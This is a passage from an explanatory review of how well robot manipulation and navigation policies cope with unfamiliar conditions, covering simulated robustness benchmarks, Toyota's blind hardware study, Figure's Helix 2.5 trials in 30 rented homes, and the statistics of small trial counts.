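| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 30 | 69 | 86 |
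| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 30 | 85 | 97 |
| Instruction | Longer or indirect wording | 25 | 59 | 86 |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor and table | 23 | 81 | 95 |

The average losses are based on the ten policies' results before the cut. The last two columns show success rates on the final test for π0 and π0.5, Physical Intelligence's 2025 successor to π0. These rates come from *Faster-WAM* (2026).

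In the worst cases, π0's success rate fell from 94 per cent on the unaltered tasks to 16 per cent when the camera moved, and to 7 per cent when the arm started in a different pose. UniVLA, another of the ten models, fell from 95 to 4 per cent when the camera moved. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. Some were, such as turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, but they also moved the camera up to twice as far away and swung it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, which anyone would notice. A person operating the robot remotely could probably still do the task from those images, so the failures count as brittleness.

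Policies with a second camera on the robot's wrist succeeded much more often. Under camera changes, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7 per cent of trials, compared with only 16.8 per cent for a version without the wrist camera. The test moved only the outside camera, so the wrist camera's view of an object in the gripper stayed the same. When the testers blacked out the outside view, three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of trials. With every camera blacked out, success fell almost to zero, so these policies were not just replaying recorded movements without using the cameras.

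LIBERO-Plus also has five levels of difficulty. Fei and colleagues graded each variant by how many of four policies solved it, from level 1 (all four) to level 5 (none). The levels therefore depend on what policies could do in 2025, not on the size of the change. *See What Matters* (2026) reports that π0.5, a newer policy that was not one of the four, solved 72.8 per cent of the level-5 variants in the Spatial group, compared with 93.5 per cent at level 1.

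Real rooms change in several ways at once. Suppose a lighting change leaves a policy with 90 per cent of its usual success and a camera change leaves it with 60 per cent. If the two effects are independent, both changes together should leave it with 54 per cent. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, and it consistently did worse than independence predicts. They measured the gap as a covariance among successful trials:

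Δ = P(both changes) − P(first change) × P(second change)

Each term is a share of the successes, weighted as if the testers had tried every combination equally often. Δ is zero if the effects are independent and negative if successes under both changes are rarer than the separate effects predict. A policy's scores on single changes therefore probably overstate how well it would do in a room with several changes.

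### Reaching for a bottle that is gone

Within the layout category, extra objects on the table reduced several policies' performance very little, but moving the target reduced it a lot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues examined how the robot behaves in such cases, using a task in which it puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot put the dressing in the basket as usual. When they moved the bottle, the robot reached for the old position. The robot's path hardly changed across the four alterations.

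The tests also measured how far an object could be moved before the policy failed. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement passed 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5's fell to zero at about 0.4. When positions were changed in the Goal group, π0.5 succeeded 38 per cent of the time, and OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

Most policies looked robust to rewording, but LIBERO-Plus shows that a policy can look this way because it ignores the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success in the Object group hardly changed, although it fell considerably on the Long tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and success fell almost to zero because the robot usually went for the original object. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) reports a similar pattern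 for one policy, which scored 98 per cent on the original Object tasks and 96 per cent with reworded instructions, but 1 per cent when the instruction named a new target.

These results count against the claim that a high LIBERO score reflects understanding of the task, but they are weaker evidence about what the same networks could learn. In the Object group, the scene alone identifies the task, which encourages the same kind of shortcut that Xing and colleagues produced with cameras. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) add in *MESA* that the harder versions of LIBERO keep its original training data, and that current policies all score too close to zero on these versions to be ranked.

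MESA removes the shortcut by including several objects and several places to put them in every training and test scene, so the image alone doesn't determine the task. Wilcox and colleagues calculate a language-following rate, L = S / (S + D), where S is the share of trials in which the robot completes the requested task and D is the share in which it completes a different one. On familiar tasks, π0.5 scored 88 per cent with one arm and 93 per cent with two, and when it failed, it usually completed no task at all. A network that Wilcox and colleagues trained from scratch scored only 19 and 35 per cent. The insensitivity to instructions in the LIBERO tests therefore seems to come largely from LIBERO's data, at least for policies built on pretrained models.

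### Paraphrases and typing errors

A policy that does use its instructions can depend on their exact wording. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller network that they trained from scratch. When π0.5 controlled two arms, paraphrasing the instruction cut its success by 64 per cent relative to the normal instruction. Removing the instruction cut success by 72 per cent, and replacing it with random English words cut it by 91 per cent. Paraphrasing lowered ACT's success by less than 1 per cent, and other changes to its instructions also had little effect, so the researchers suspect that ACT ignores them.

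They also gave π0.5 the instruction for a different task, which cut success by 88 per cent. A robot that follows instructions should stop doing the original task, so this drop is not a fault. The drop from paraphrasing is a fault, because a person would treat the two sentences as the same request. A policy can therefore fail by ignoring a change that matters or by reacting to one that does not, and an average over many kinds of change may hide which fault it has.

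LIBERO-Para, a set of paraphrased LIBERO instructions, tests the second fault directly. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran a range of VLAs and world action models on it without training them on paraphrases, and they succeeded between 51 and 82 per cent of the time. The models ranked differently on LIBERO-Plus, where OpenPI, the openly released version of Physical Intelligence's models, came first with 85 per cent and UnifoLM-VLA-0 came third. On the paraphrases, UnifoLM-VLA-0 came first and OpenPI fourth.

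The way a tester changes the instruction also matters. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the success rate of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 stayed at 61 or 62 per cent across three strengths of paraphrase, but fell from 61 per cent with the mildest level of typing errors to 42.5 per cent with the strongest. Increasing the camera shift reduced it more, from 63 to 29 per cent.

### Trained policies in late 2026

π0.5 is well ahead of most policies that anyone can download, which makes averages across policies misleading. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, tested 12 released VLAs in 270 new simulated scenes without further training. Average success was 22.3 per cent. SimpleVLA-RL, with a reported 99.1 per cent on LIBERO, managed 8.0 per cent. π0.5 reached 57.0 per cent, and no other policy exceeded 34.

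Some scenes were new examples of familiar kinds of task. Others used task structures, object categories, layouts or wordings that the reference training data did not cover. The 12 policies averaged 32.9 per cent on the familiar kinds and 7.2 per cent on the unfamiliar ones, although π0.5 reached 45.5 per cent on the unfamiliar ones. The policies did worst on unfamiliar tasks that combine several skills. Nine of the 12 never completed one, and π0.5 succeeded 22 per cent of the time. Even in familiar settings, the policies averaged only 16 per cent on spatial tasks, in which the target, its reference object or the described direction changes.

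Xiao and colleagues also combined changes and scored the policies by how much of their normal success they kept. The average score was 16.5 out of 100 when the combined changes all belonged to one category, such as errors in the robot's movement, and 2.9 when they came from three categories. These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers picked the combinations that most damaged two reference policies.

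MESA is a fairer test because Wilcox and colleagues fine-tuned each policy on about 7,000 demonstrations from the simulator. π0.5 again did best, averaging 52 per cent across the single-arm tests and 49 per cent across the two-armed ones. Its scores fell little when the training demonstrations left out one side of the table. It was weakest on objects from categories that the demonstrations never included, scoring 26 per cent with one arm and 19 per cent with two.

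The language-following rate, L, helps to explain that fall. For π0.5 with two arms and unfamiliar categories, S was 18.6 per cent and L was 28.7 per cent. Rearranging the formula gives a D of roughly 46 per cent, so the robot completed the wrong task more than twice as often as the right one. It often moved well enough to complete a task but acted on the wrong object. GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose language model with no robot training for these tasks, succeeded in 52 per cent of its trials on the same objects, so they were recognisable in the simulator.

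Household tasks are longer, and most policies can't yet do enough of them for a robustness test to be informative. For *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that a policy completes in at least 12 of 20 trials under normal conditions. GR00T N1.5 met that threshold on four of the 16 tasks they tried: soaking a pan, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. Another policy succeeded in 1 of 40 trials and a third in 2 of 40, so the researchers left both out.

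GR00T N1.5 had a 74 per cent success rate across the four tasks under normal conditions. Dimming the lights to 40 per cent strength lowered the rate by 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Strong blur reduced it to zero, and every robot that had previously succeeded failed before the first stage of its task. Randomly shifting and turning the robot's base, with standard deviations of 10 cm and 10 degrees, lowered the rate by 26 points on average and by 55 points on the sink task. So an error that would be harmless in navigation can make the manipulation that follows fail.

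Wang and colleagues paired each altered trial with a normal one that had the same starting scene and random seed, so they could see individual outcomes change. Dimming the lights to 60 per cent turned five successes into failures and seven failures into successes, out of 80 pairs. The success rate barely changed, but dimming that would matter little to a person changed the result of about one trial in seven. Many of these trials must have been close to the line between success and failure.

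The better policies now handle changes in lighting and background fairly well. Most of the changes that still cause trouble require a different movement or a new connection between a word and an object. Camera position is the exception, since changing it requires neither but still causes trouble. It was also the exception in Gao and colleagues' physical trials, and it remains π0.5's weakest category on LIBERO-Plus.

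### Would more data fix it?

In Colosseum V2, Morgan and colleagues trained the policies on 100 demonstrations per task, which may have been too few for them to learn the tasks properly. π0.5 averaged only 12.6 per cent on the two-armed tasks before anything was changed, and the relative losses of such a weak policy are not very informative. ACT did better on unaltered tasks, at 44.5 per cent with two arms, but lost far more when the scene's appearance changed. The researchers suggest that overfitting by ACT and insufficient fine-tuning of π0.5 may explain the difference.

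MESA suggests that the number of demonstrations matters less than what the model learned beforehand. π0.5 with 10 demonstrations per task beat π0 with 100. Wilcox and colleagues also doubled the training set by adding demonstrations of 736 more tasks, with the same verbs but different objects. This produced no consistent gain, and π0.5's score on unfamiliar categories went from 26 to 23 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. However, they kept the total amount of training fixed, so the policies trained less on each demonstration.

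Varied training data help much more when they vary in the same ways as the test. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds and wording, and with added image noise and objects. Its success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 68 to 80 per cent overall and from 56 to 93 per cent under camera changes, but only from 22 to 30 per cent with a different starting pose.

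Much of this difference comes from how the researchers made the recordings. They replayed the original demonstrations' movements in the altered scenes and kept the runs that succeeded. That works when a new camera angle or wallpaper changes only the image. It can't produce a demonstration from a new starting pose, because the old movement is no longer correct, and the researchers left out moved targets for a similar reason. The camera changes were also a fairly easy test of generalisation, since the training and test angles differed by 5 degrees.

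RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 two-armed tasks, shows how much can depend on the training scenes. Its randomised version varies clutter, background, lighting, table height and instructions, as *LeanWAM* (2026) describes. Chen and colleagues give results for policies under two training regimes:

| Policy | Clean training: clean test (%) | Clean training: randomised test (%) | Mixed training: clean test (%) | Mixed training: randomised test (%) |
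|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 77.8 | 1.9 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| FastWAM-Joint | 69.8 | 1.3 | 90.8 | 90.3 |
| MVG-WAM | 72.6 | 29.2 | 92.5 | 91.6 |

FastWAM failed almost completely in randomised scenes when it was trained only on clean ones. When it was trained on both, it performed equally well in both. Mixed training used 550 demonstrations per task instead of 50, which explains part of the improvement, but more demonstrations alone probably would not have closed the gap between clean and randomised scenes. Both the failure and the recovery reflect which scenes the policy had seen in training. A score of 92 per cent on randomised scenes after training on such scenes is therefore weak evidence of how the policy would handle a kind of change that the randomisation left out.

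Training can also target a policy's failures. Xiao and colleagues collected the scenes in which all 12 policies had failed every trial, set some aside for testing, and gathered successful demonstrations in the rest and in variants of them. Fine-tuning π0.5 on these demonstrations raised its success rate on six held-out scenes by 72 points. Training it separately on combined changes raised its robustness score on 11 held-out scenes by 32 points, while training on a larger set of LIBERO-Plus recordings, in which only one condition changed at a time, raised it by 11.

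These large gains are evidence against the idea that the networks are incapable of such tasks. But the test used only six scenes, which came from the same pool as the training scenes. The method also requires someone to find the failures first and demonstrate what the robot should have done.

### Do world action models cope better?

A model that has learned to predict video might handle changes in appearance better than one that only outputs movements. The best recent results on LIBERO-Plus are encouraging. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent, 2.1 points above π0.5, for a world action model without large-scale pretraining on robot data. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) reports 84.5 per cent for another.

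But world action models vary as much as VLAs do. In Chen and colleagues' tests, FastWAM-Joint scored 68.7 per cent, slightly below the older OpenVLA-OFT. When the background changed, it scored 58 per cent and OpenVLA-OFT scored 93. *Faster-WAM* starts from the same pretrained video network as Fast-WAM and matches it on ordinary LIBERO, but scores 78.3 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, 27 points higher. Robustness evidently depends a good deal on how developers connect the robot's movements to the video network.

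Differences in training data, network size and test procedure also affect comparisons between published scores. *Elucidating the Design Space* leaves out a rival model, UniWAM, because UniWAM's developers fine-tuned it on LIBERO-Plus before testing it there. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a VLA called ABot-M0 scored 80.0 per cent on LIBERO-Plus without this fine-tuning, compared with 96.8 per cent on LIBERO.

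*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison by adding future prediction in four ways to a policy that only predicted actions. All four raised success on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, and on RoboTwin the gains were largest for long tasks. Learning to predict the future gave a bigger gain than the extra network capacity alone. Prediction seems to help, but the ΔWAM paper says its method does not by itself solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of a scene.

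### From the simulator to a physical arm

Simulated images look unreal, and simulated contact is cruder than real contact. These flaws alone can't explain why a policy does worse when the camera moves, because the scene looks equally unreal before and after the move. But they could make the drop in performance larger or smaller than it would be on a physical robot.

Morgan and colleagues checked this by rebuilding five of their tasks with a physical arm. They trained ACT on 60 demonstrations of each and ran 20 trials of every task under seven conditions, which gave 35 pairs of success rates to compare. Simulated and physical results had an R² of 0.49, meaning that a straight line relating the two accounts for about half of the variation. The fitted line is

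simulated success = 0.86 × physical success + 15.1

in percentage points, so a task that works half the time on the physical arm would work about 58 per cent of the time in the simulator.

Simulation and hardware matched better on relative losses, differing by an average of 12.3 points when the researchers divided each result by the success rate without any change. A simulator like this one can therefore give a rough idea of which changes will hurt performance, but it can't reliably predict success rates.

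The check covered one small policy. Most of its conditions changed colours, and the rest changed the object's size or removed the instruction. It left out changes to camera position and randomised object positions, which are among the most damaging changes in simulation. Colosseum V2 also simulates only rigid objects, so it offers no evidence about towels or cables.

Wilcox and colleagues instead compared MESA's ranking of policies with that of RoboArena, a platform on which people judge pairs of physical robot trials without knowing which policy produced them. The two rankings broadly agreed for five types of policy, with π0.5 first and π0-FAST, a variant of π0, second. The agreement is about methods rather than individual trained policies, since the policies on the physical robots had learned from physical recordings and those in MESA from simulated ones. Without further training, the physically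 trained policies succeeded too rarely in the simulator to be ranked.

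## Trials on physical robots in unfamiliar rooms

Testing a robot on real towels and beds takes time and labor because somebody has to crumple the towels again or scatter the toys back over the floor after every trial. Hardware studies therefore run far fewer trials than simulations do, so an impressive result may be partly luck.

### How many trials a result needs

If a policy's true success rate is p and testers run n independent trials, the measured rate will typically differ from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the *standard error*. About 95 per cent of the time, it will fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. For a policy that succeeds half the time, that margin is about 14 percentage points either way with 50 trials and about 31 with ten. Gao and colleagues' main comparison used five trials per condition. With five trials, the same policy would score at least 80 per cent or at most 20 per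 cent three times in eight.

Comparing two policies takes more trials, because both measured rates contain error. Suppose one policy succeeds 50 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers need nearly 400 trials of each. With only 50 trials of each, they have the same chance only if the better policy succeeds about 76 per cent of the time.

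### Toyota's blind comparison

The Toyota Research Institute took unusual care over these problems when it tested whether pretraining on many tasks improves a policy. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which combined the institute's own recordings of more than 500 tasks with public robot data. They then fine-tuned copies of the policy on single tasks and compared them with policies of the same design, each trained on only one task. They ran 1,800 trials on two-armed tabletop robots and more than 47,000 in simulation.

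For each physical trial, an operator arranged the objects to match a reference picture laid over the live camera image. The operator ran every policy from that arrangement, in random order and without knowing which was which, and reset the scene each time. The random order kept gradual changes, such as fading daylight, from favouring one policy. A second group rechecked about 27 per cent of the recorded trials and disagreed with the original judgement of whether the robot had succeeded in 2.3 per cent of them.

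The physical tests used three short tasks from the pretraining data and five long ones that were new to the pretrained policy, such as coring and slicing an apple. Each policy had 50 trials on each task in each condition. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the success rates of the fine-tuned and single-task policies differed by more than chance would explain.

| Test | Fine-tuned policy better | No clear difference | Fine-tuned policy worse |
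|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, familiar tasks, usual conditions | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Physical, familiar tasks, changed conditions | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Physical, new long tasks, usual conditions | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Simulated, familiar tasks, usual conditions | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Simulated, familiar tasks, changed conditions | 10 | 5 | 1 |

In simulation, pretraining made little difference on most tasks until the testers changed the lighting, textures and camera. Most success rates then fell, but they fell more for the single-task policies than for the fine-tuned ones. On physical robots, the results for individual tasks are less clear, as expected with 50 trials each. When results were pooled across tasks, the fine-tuned policies did better on physical robots in both usual and changed conditions.

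The pretrained policy did not have this advantage before fine-tuning. On physical robots, it did worse than the single-task policies under usual conditions and on an unfamiliar robot station, but about as well with unfamiliar objects. Barreiros and colleagues suspect that its small language component made it hard to steer with instructions. Pretraining therefore helped mainly as a starting point for specialized policies.

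Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations the specialist policies needed. *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2026) lists 229 demonstrations for setting a breakfast table. A pretrained policy fine-tuned on 15 per cent of them, or about 34, completed more of the task on average than a policy trained from scratch on all 229.

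The hardware tests covered only two kinds of change. In one, the researchers moved the task to a robot station absent from its fine-tuning data, and each station had a meaningfully different camera and robot configuration. In the other, they added clutter and used at least five new versions of each important object. They had informally tried many other changes beforehand and avoided those that made the policies fail too often, because it is hard to tell which of two policies is better when both fail. That was sensible for a comparison, but it means the results understate how badly such policies can break down. The researchers did not test the five long tasks under changed conditions on hardware.

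After the trials, the researchers found a coding error that had wrongly scaled some of the study's pretraining data. Repeating the physical tests would have been too expensive, so they checked the effect in simulation, where a corrected policy did better under changed conditions. Separately, a fine-tuned policy turned a cup upside down in only 33.5 per cent of simulated attempts, largely because the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials. It stopped freezing when the testers changed the scene's appearance.

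Barreiros and colleagues also tested only one trained network of each kind. Training the same design again from different random starting values could produce a better or worse policy, and their margins of error don't account for this variation. They warn that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise", because the effects are small and most studies run too few trials to detect them.

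### Homes outside the training data

Toyota's robots worked at laboratory tables, whereas Physical Intelligence set out to test whether a policy could work in an unfamiliar house. The company's announcement of its model, *π0.5* (2025), calls generalisation a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity.

π0.5 learned from about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots with arms, made in roughly 104 homes. Its training also included data from other kinds of robot, laboratory recordings, spoken instructions from human supervisors, and pictures and text from the web. Some examples taught it to name the next step of a chore from the camera image, so that it could divide a long job such as cleaning a kitchen into short ones.

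*π0.5* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, notes that developers commonly test VLAs in places that match the training data, but all of its own experiments took place in new places. Most measurements come from mock homes, where testers could repeat the same conditions, and the final evaluation used three real homes.

Success in three homes shows that a robot can work in a new home, but not that it usually will. A robot that could work in only 37 per cent of similar homes would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so three successes are compatible with failure in more than half of all homes. By the same calculation, 30 successes in 30 randomly chosen homes would lower the upper limit on the share of failing homes to about 10 per cent.

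Physical Intelligence's later model π0.7 accepts more detailed prompts, which can include the task, step-by-step language, a generated picture of the intended result, and information about how a demonstration went. Training with these extra labels lets the model use recordings of mixed quality without treating them all as equally good examples. The company reports that π0.7 follows varied instructions in unfamiliar places, including instructions for tasks that have several stages or involve kitchen appliances. It also reports that a robot folded laundry although the training data did not show that robot doing so, which is evidence of transfer to a new robot body rather than just to a new home.

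### Figure's thirty rented homes

Figure, which builds humanoid robots, ran a much larger home test in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots controlled by a model called Helix 2.5 to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, called "doing work in unseen places" the holy grail of robotics and said the robots worked "without any new training".

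Park Jeong-hwan (2026) describes Figure's results and rules in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, an article for the Korean PyTorch community. Figure ran each chore 140 times with Helix 2.5 and 140 times with a version without pretraining.

| Chore | What counted as success | Without pretraining | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the bed | Two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
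| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's own text gives the unpretrained total as 9 per cent, but the counts work out at 8.3.

Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as failed if a person had to step in for safety. The robot had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. Testers threw the toys about and left the towels crumpled instead of returning them to set positions. Zhidongxi's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes Figure's video, in which the robot misses a toy, changes its angle and tries again. It takes more than five minutes to fold four towels.

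Adcock's phrase "without any new training" is true of the homes. Figure had collected no data in them and did not adjust the model for them. The toys, towels and bedding were also missing from the data used to teach the chores, as an AI model and then human reviewers had confirmed. But the robot had been trained on the chores. Engineers fine-tuned a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each of the three, with data from other places, and used that version in every home. The test therefore covers new rooms and objects but not new tasks.

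Helix 2.5 had also encountered the chores in pretraining. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes the pretraining dataset, which the company collects from people through a phone app. According to Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, none of the three chores made up more than 1.90 per cent of the pretraining data. Tencent Technology also reports that Index now grows by about 35 minutes of recording every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, 1.9 per cent of one day's recordings would be about 960 hours, so the model may have learned from many people folding towels.

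Pretraining on Index clearly helped. The two versions had the same design, task data and test conditions, and ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind. But the weaker version started from random weights, so the gap shows that pretraining on Index is much better than no pretraining. It doesn't show that Index is better than pretraining on web images and text, the usual starting point for a VLA, or on recordings from other robots.

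### How precise is 56 per cent?

The success rate was 56.4 per cent (237 of 420 trials), with a standard error of 2.4 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 52 to 61 per cent.

That interval is too narrow because it treats the 420 trials as independent, and they took place in only 30 homes. If one bedroom leaves the robot no space to walk around the bed, most attempts at that bed will fail for the same reason. A second trial there adds less information than a trial in another house. With m trials per home and a correlation of ρ between outcomes in the same home, the variance grows by a factor of about

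1 + (m − 1)ρ

Figure ran an average of 14 trials per home with Helix 2.5. A correlation of 0.1 between outcomes in the same home would multiply the variance by 2.3 and widen the interval to about 49 to 64 per cent, and a correlation of 0.2 would widen it to about 47 to 65 per cent. These values are examples, since calculating the real correlation would require results for each home. It must be below 1, because at 1 the robot would always succeed in some homes and always fail in the others, and GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports successes in all 30 homes.

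The benefit of pretraining is too large for this problem to explain. The two versions differ by 48 points, and the margin of error would be about 20 even if each home counted as one trial.

No correction of this kind can make up for the choice of homes. Figure picked rental properties in one region, and GeekPark's reporter thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. The interval applies only to homes like these, and the rate could be quite different in a crowded flat with poor lighting or a house with a dog.

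A household would also want more than one chore done. If each of three chores succeeds 56 per cent of the time and the outcomes are independent, all three succeed about 18 per cent of the time, or 17 per cent using the separate rates for the bed, the towels and the toys. The true figure would be higher if some homes are easier for every chore, but it can't exceed 40 per cent, the success rate for the toys alone.

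The same multiplication lowers success rates on long chores. A robot that deals correctly with each toy 94 per cent of the time, independently, will clear all 14 in only about 42 per cent of trials. Figure's 40 per cent for toys is therefore compatible with a robot that picks up nearly everything, which might be fairly satisfactory to someone who only wants most of the toys off the floor. However, a success rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A trial counts as one failure whether the robot left a teddy bear behind the sofa or had to be stopped before its hand hit a lamp.

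### Does more human data mean more finished chores?

Figure says that its results follow a scaling law, a regular relation between the amount of training data and a model's performance. Companies have used such laws to guide investment in language models, because they can estimate what a larger training run will achieve before paying for it. Figure has a large financial stake in the idea, as GeekPark reports that the company has made an initial commitment of 3.5 billion dollars for computing power.

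Figure pretrained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest set eight times the size of the smallest. It kept model size and later training the same. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. Figure used the results from the three smaller datasets to forecast the error of the model trained on the largest, and the forecast was off by 0.54 per cent of the total change in error across the four models.

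This was a real and accurate forecast, but of prediction error, which Park and Levine's simulations showed to be a poor guide to how often a robot succeeds. To show that more human data produces more finished chores, Figure would have to test all four models in the homes and count the bed and towel chores each one finishes. Its published home trials compare only two amounts of Index data, none and all of it, so they can't show whether another eightfold increase would raise the 56 per cent result to 90 or only to 60.

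In the Toyota study, Barreiros and colleagues pretrained policies on four amounts of data and measured how much of five unfamiliar tasks each policy completed in simulation. When they fine-tuned on 15 per cent of the available demonstrations, every increase in pretraining data brought a statistically clear improvement, with no sudden jumps. With plenty of demonstrations of the task itself, a smaller pretraining set could be enough. The policies completed the tasks too rarely for success rates to distinguish them, so the researchers scored partial progress. This performance is also short of what reliable work in a home would require.

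Physical Intelligence studied a different way of learning from people, pretraining on robot data and adding recordings of human hands only during fine-tuning. In one test, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, while only the human recordings showed how to sort the eggs by colour. The benefit from the human recordings appeared as the robot data became more varied. With little pretraining, the network represented human and robot movements very differently, but with more varied pretraining the two representations came to overlap, which Physical Intelligence offers as a possible explanation for the benefit.

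Figure reversed the order, training Helix 2.5 first on human data alone, and reports a large gain. The companies used different robots, tasks and amounts of data, so the results don't contradict each other. They suggest that how much a robot can learn from recordings of people depends on what else it has learned, so a curve measured under one training recipe may not hold under another.

### Objections from rival engineers

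GeekPark reports that two engineers criticised the Helix 2.5 results soon after Figure published them. Tony Zhao, who helped create the ACT method and now runs Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. A robot that fails in 183 of 420 trials cannot be left alone with breakable things, children or pets.

Zhao's company, Sunday, is developing a competing home robot and has its own figures to promote. Its ACT-2 model folded clothes in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1 per cent. GeekPark rightly warns against comparing this directly with Figure's 62 per cent for towels, because each Sunday attempt involved one garment and each Figure attempt involved four towels. At 99.1 per cent per garment, ACT-2 would fold four in a row about 96 per cent of the time. The gap is still large, but this adjustment does not account for differences in the items, the rooms or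 the rules for success.

Nikolai Ensslen, a former chief executive of the motion-control company Synapticon, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but argued that they prove that imitation learning does not generalise. On this view, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

Under this definition, we can't tell whether a robot fails because the task is hard or because the home is new. We would also need its success rate in familiar homes. If a robot made the bed 67 per cent of the time both in the homes where it trained and in new ones, its failures would come from the difficulty of making beds, not from the move. If it scored 99 per cent in familiar homes and 67 per cent in new ones, most of its failures in new homes would be failures of generalisation.

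Figure has published something close to such a comparison. It tested its previous model, Helix 02, on the same chores after training it on data from the test location. Tencent Technology reports that Helix 2.5 achieved a similar success rate in unfamiliar homes with half as much task data. This is modest evidence against Ensslen's reading, because the two models also had different pretraining. A cleaner test would be to run one version of Helix 2.5 in both familiar and unfamiliar homes.

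Zhao's objection still holds despite this argument, because someone who buys a robot to make the bed has little reason to care whether it fails because the bedroom is unfamiliar or because duvets are hard to handle.

In an earlier public exchange with Figure, Zhao asked why Helix 02 had handled only plastic dishes in its demonstration, and Adcock responded with a video of the robot handling glassware. Figure's own position is milder than some of its publicity. Tencent Technology notes that the company does not regard the general-purpose humanoid as a solved problem, and presents Helix 2.5 as first evidence that whole-body skills can transfer from people to unfamiliar places.

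### Letting outsiders run the test

Toyota, Physical Intelligence and Figure all tested their own policies on tasks they chose themselves. Even an honest developer will tend to pick chores that suit its robot. Making a bed, for example, requires no stairs, hot liquids or conversation. A company can also try ten chores and publish the best three, or wait until the results look good. The strict scoring in the 30 homes does not prevent this, because the choice comes before the first trial.

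Wilcox and colleagues checked their simulated rankings against RoboArena, a platform for blind paired comparisons in which evaluators in different places choose the tasks and settings. The comparisons cover many of both, so a developer can't easily prepare for them. *RoboArena* (2025) contrasts this with a typical conventional test, which had a fixed list of 17 tasks and 44 trials per policy. With 44 trials, the margin of error on a success rate near one half is about 15 percentage points, so the test could rank two similar policies in the wrong order.

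To check whether a limited number of paired comparisons gives the right ranking, the researchers compared that ranking with a more complete one. After each paired comparison, they asked the evaluator to run the other five policies on the same task. They then ranked all seven policies by their average progress across every task.

A policy can rank first and still fail most of the time. π0.5 led the RoboArena ranking that Wilcox and colleagues used, but this shows only that it did better than the other entrants. The seven policies in the original study were also closely related, since all were developed from either π0 or PaliGemma, a Google model pretrained on images and text. RoboArena accepted only publicly available policies for one standard robot-arm set-up, so its results can't be used to check what a company reports about its own humanoid.

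## Experiments on learned navigation and walking

Navigation tolerates larger errors than manipulation does, so if learned navigation policies are also brittle, the need for precision can't be the only cause. Researchers also share public navigation tests, which makes systems from different developers easier to compare than robots that fold towels in rented homes. Walking is a narrower skill than navigation or manipulation, and learned policies have transferred from simulation to physical robots more successfully for walking than for almost any other skill.

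### Three kinds of navigation test

In an *object-goal* test, the robot starts in a home it has no map of and has to find any example of a named object, such as a bed. Gervet, Chintala and colleagues used typical rules in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022). At each step the robot can move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees or stop. It succeeds if it stops within a metre of a bed, and fails if it stops elsewhere, runs out of steps or hits things more than 20 times. Driving past a bed doesn't count, because the robot has to recognise that it has arrived.

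In a *route-following* test, the robot gets directions in words, usually typed, for example to leave the closet, cross the bedroom and wait by the bathtub. It normally has to stop within 3 metres of the right place. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) distinguishes this test, which requires following a described path, from the other, which requires exploring without directions. The best-known route-following test, R2R (Room-to-Room), uses scans of real buildings. One part has new directions in buildings from the training data, and another uses buildings that were not in the training data. The R2R results below come from the second part.

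In an *image-goal* test, the robot gets a photograph taken at its destination. If the destination is out of sight, testers first drive the robot along the route, then give it a series of photographs from that drive to follow. So the building can be absent from the policy's training data even though someone has already recorded the route.
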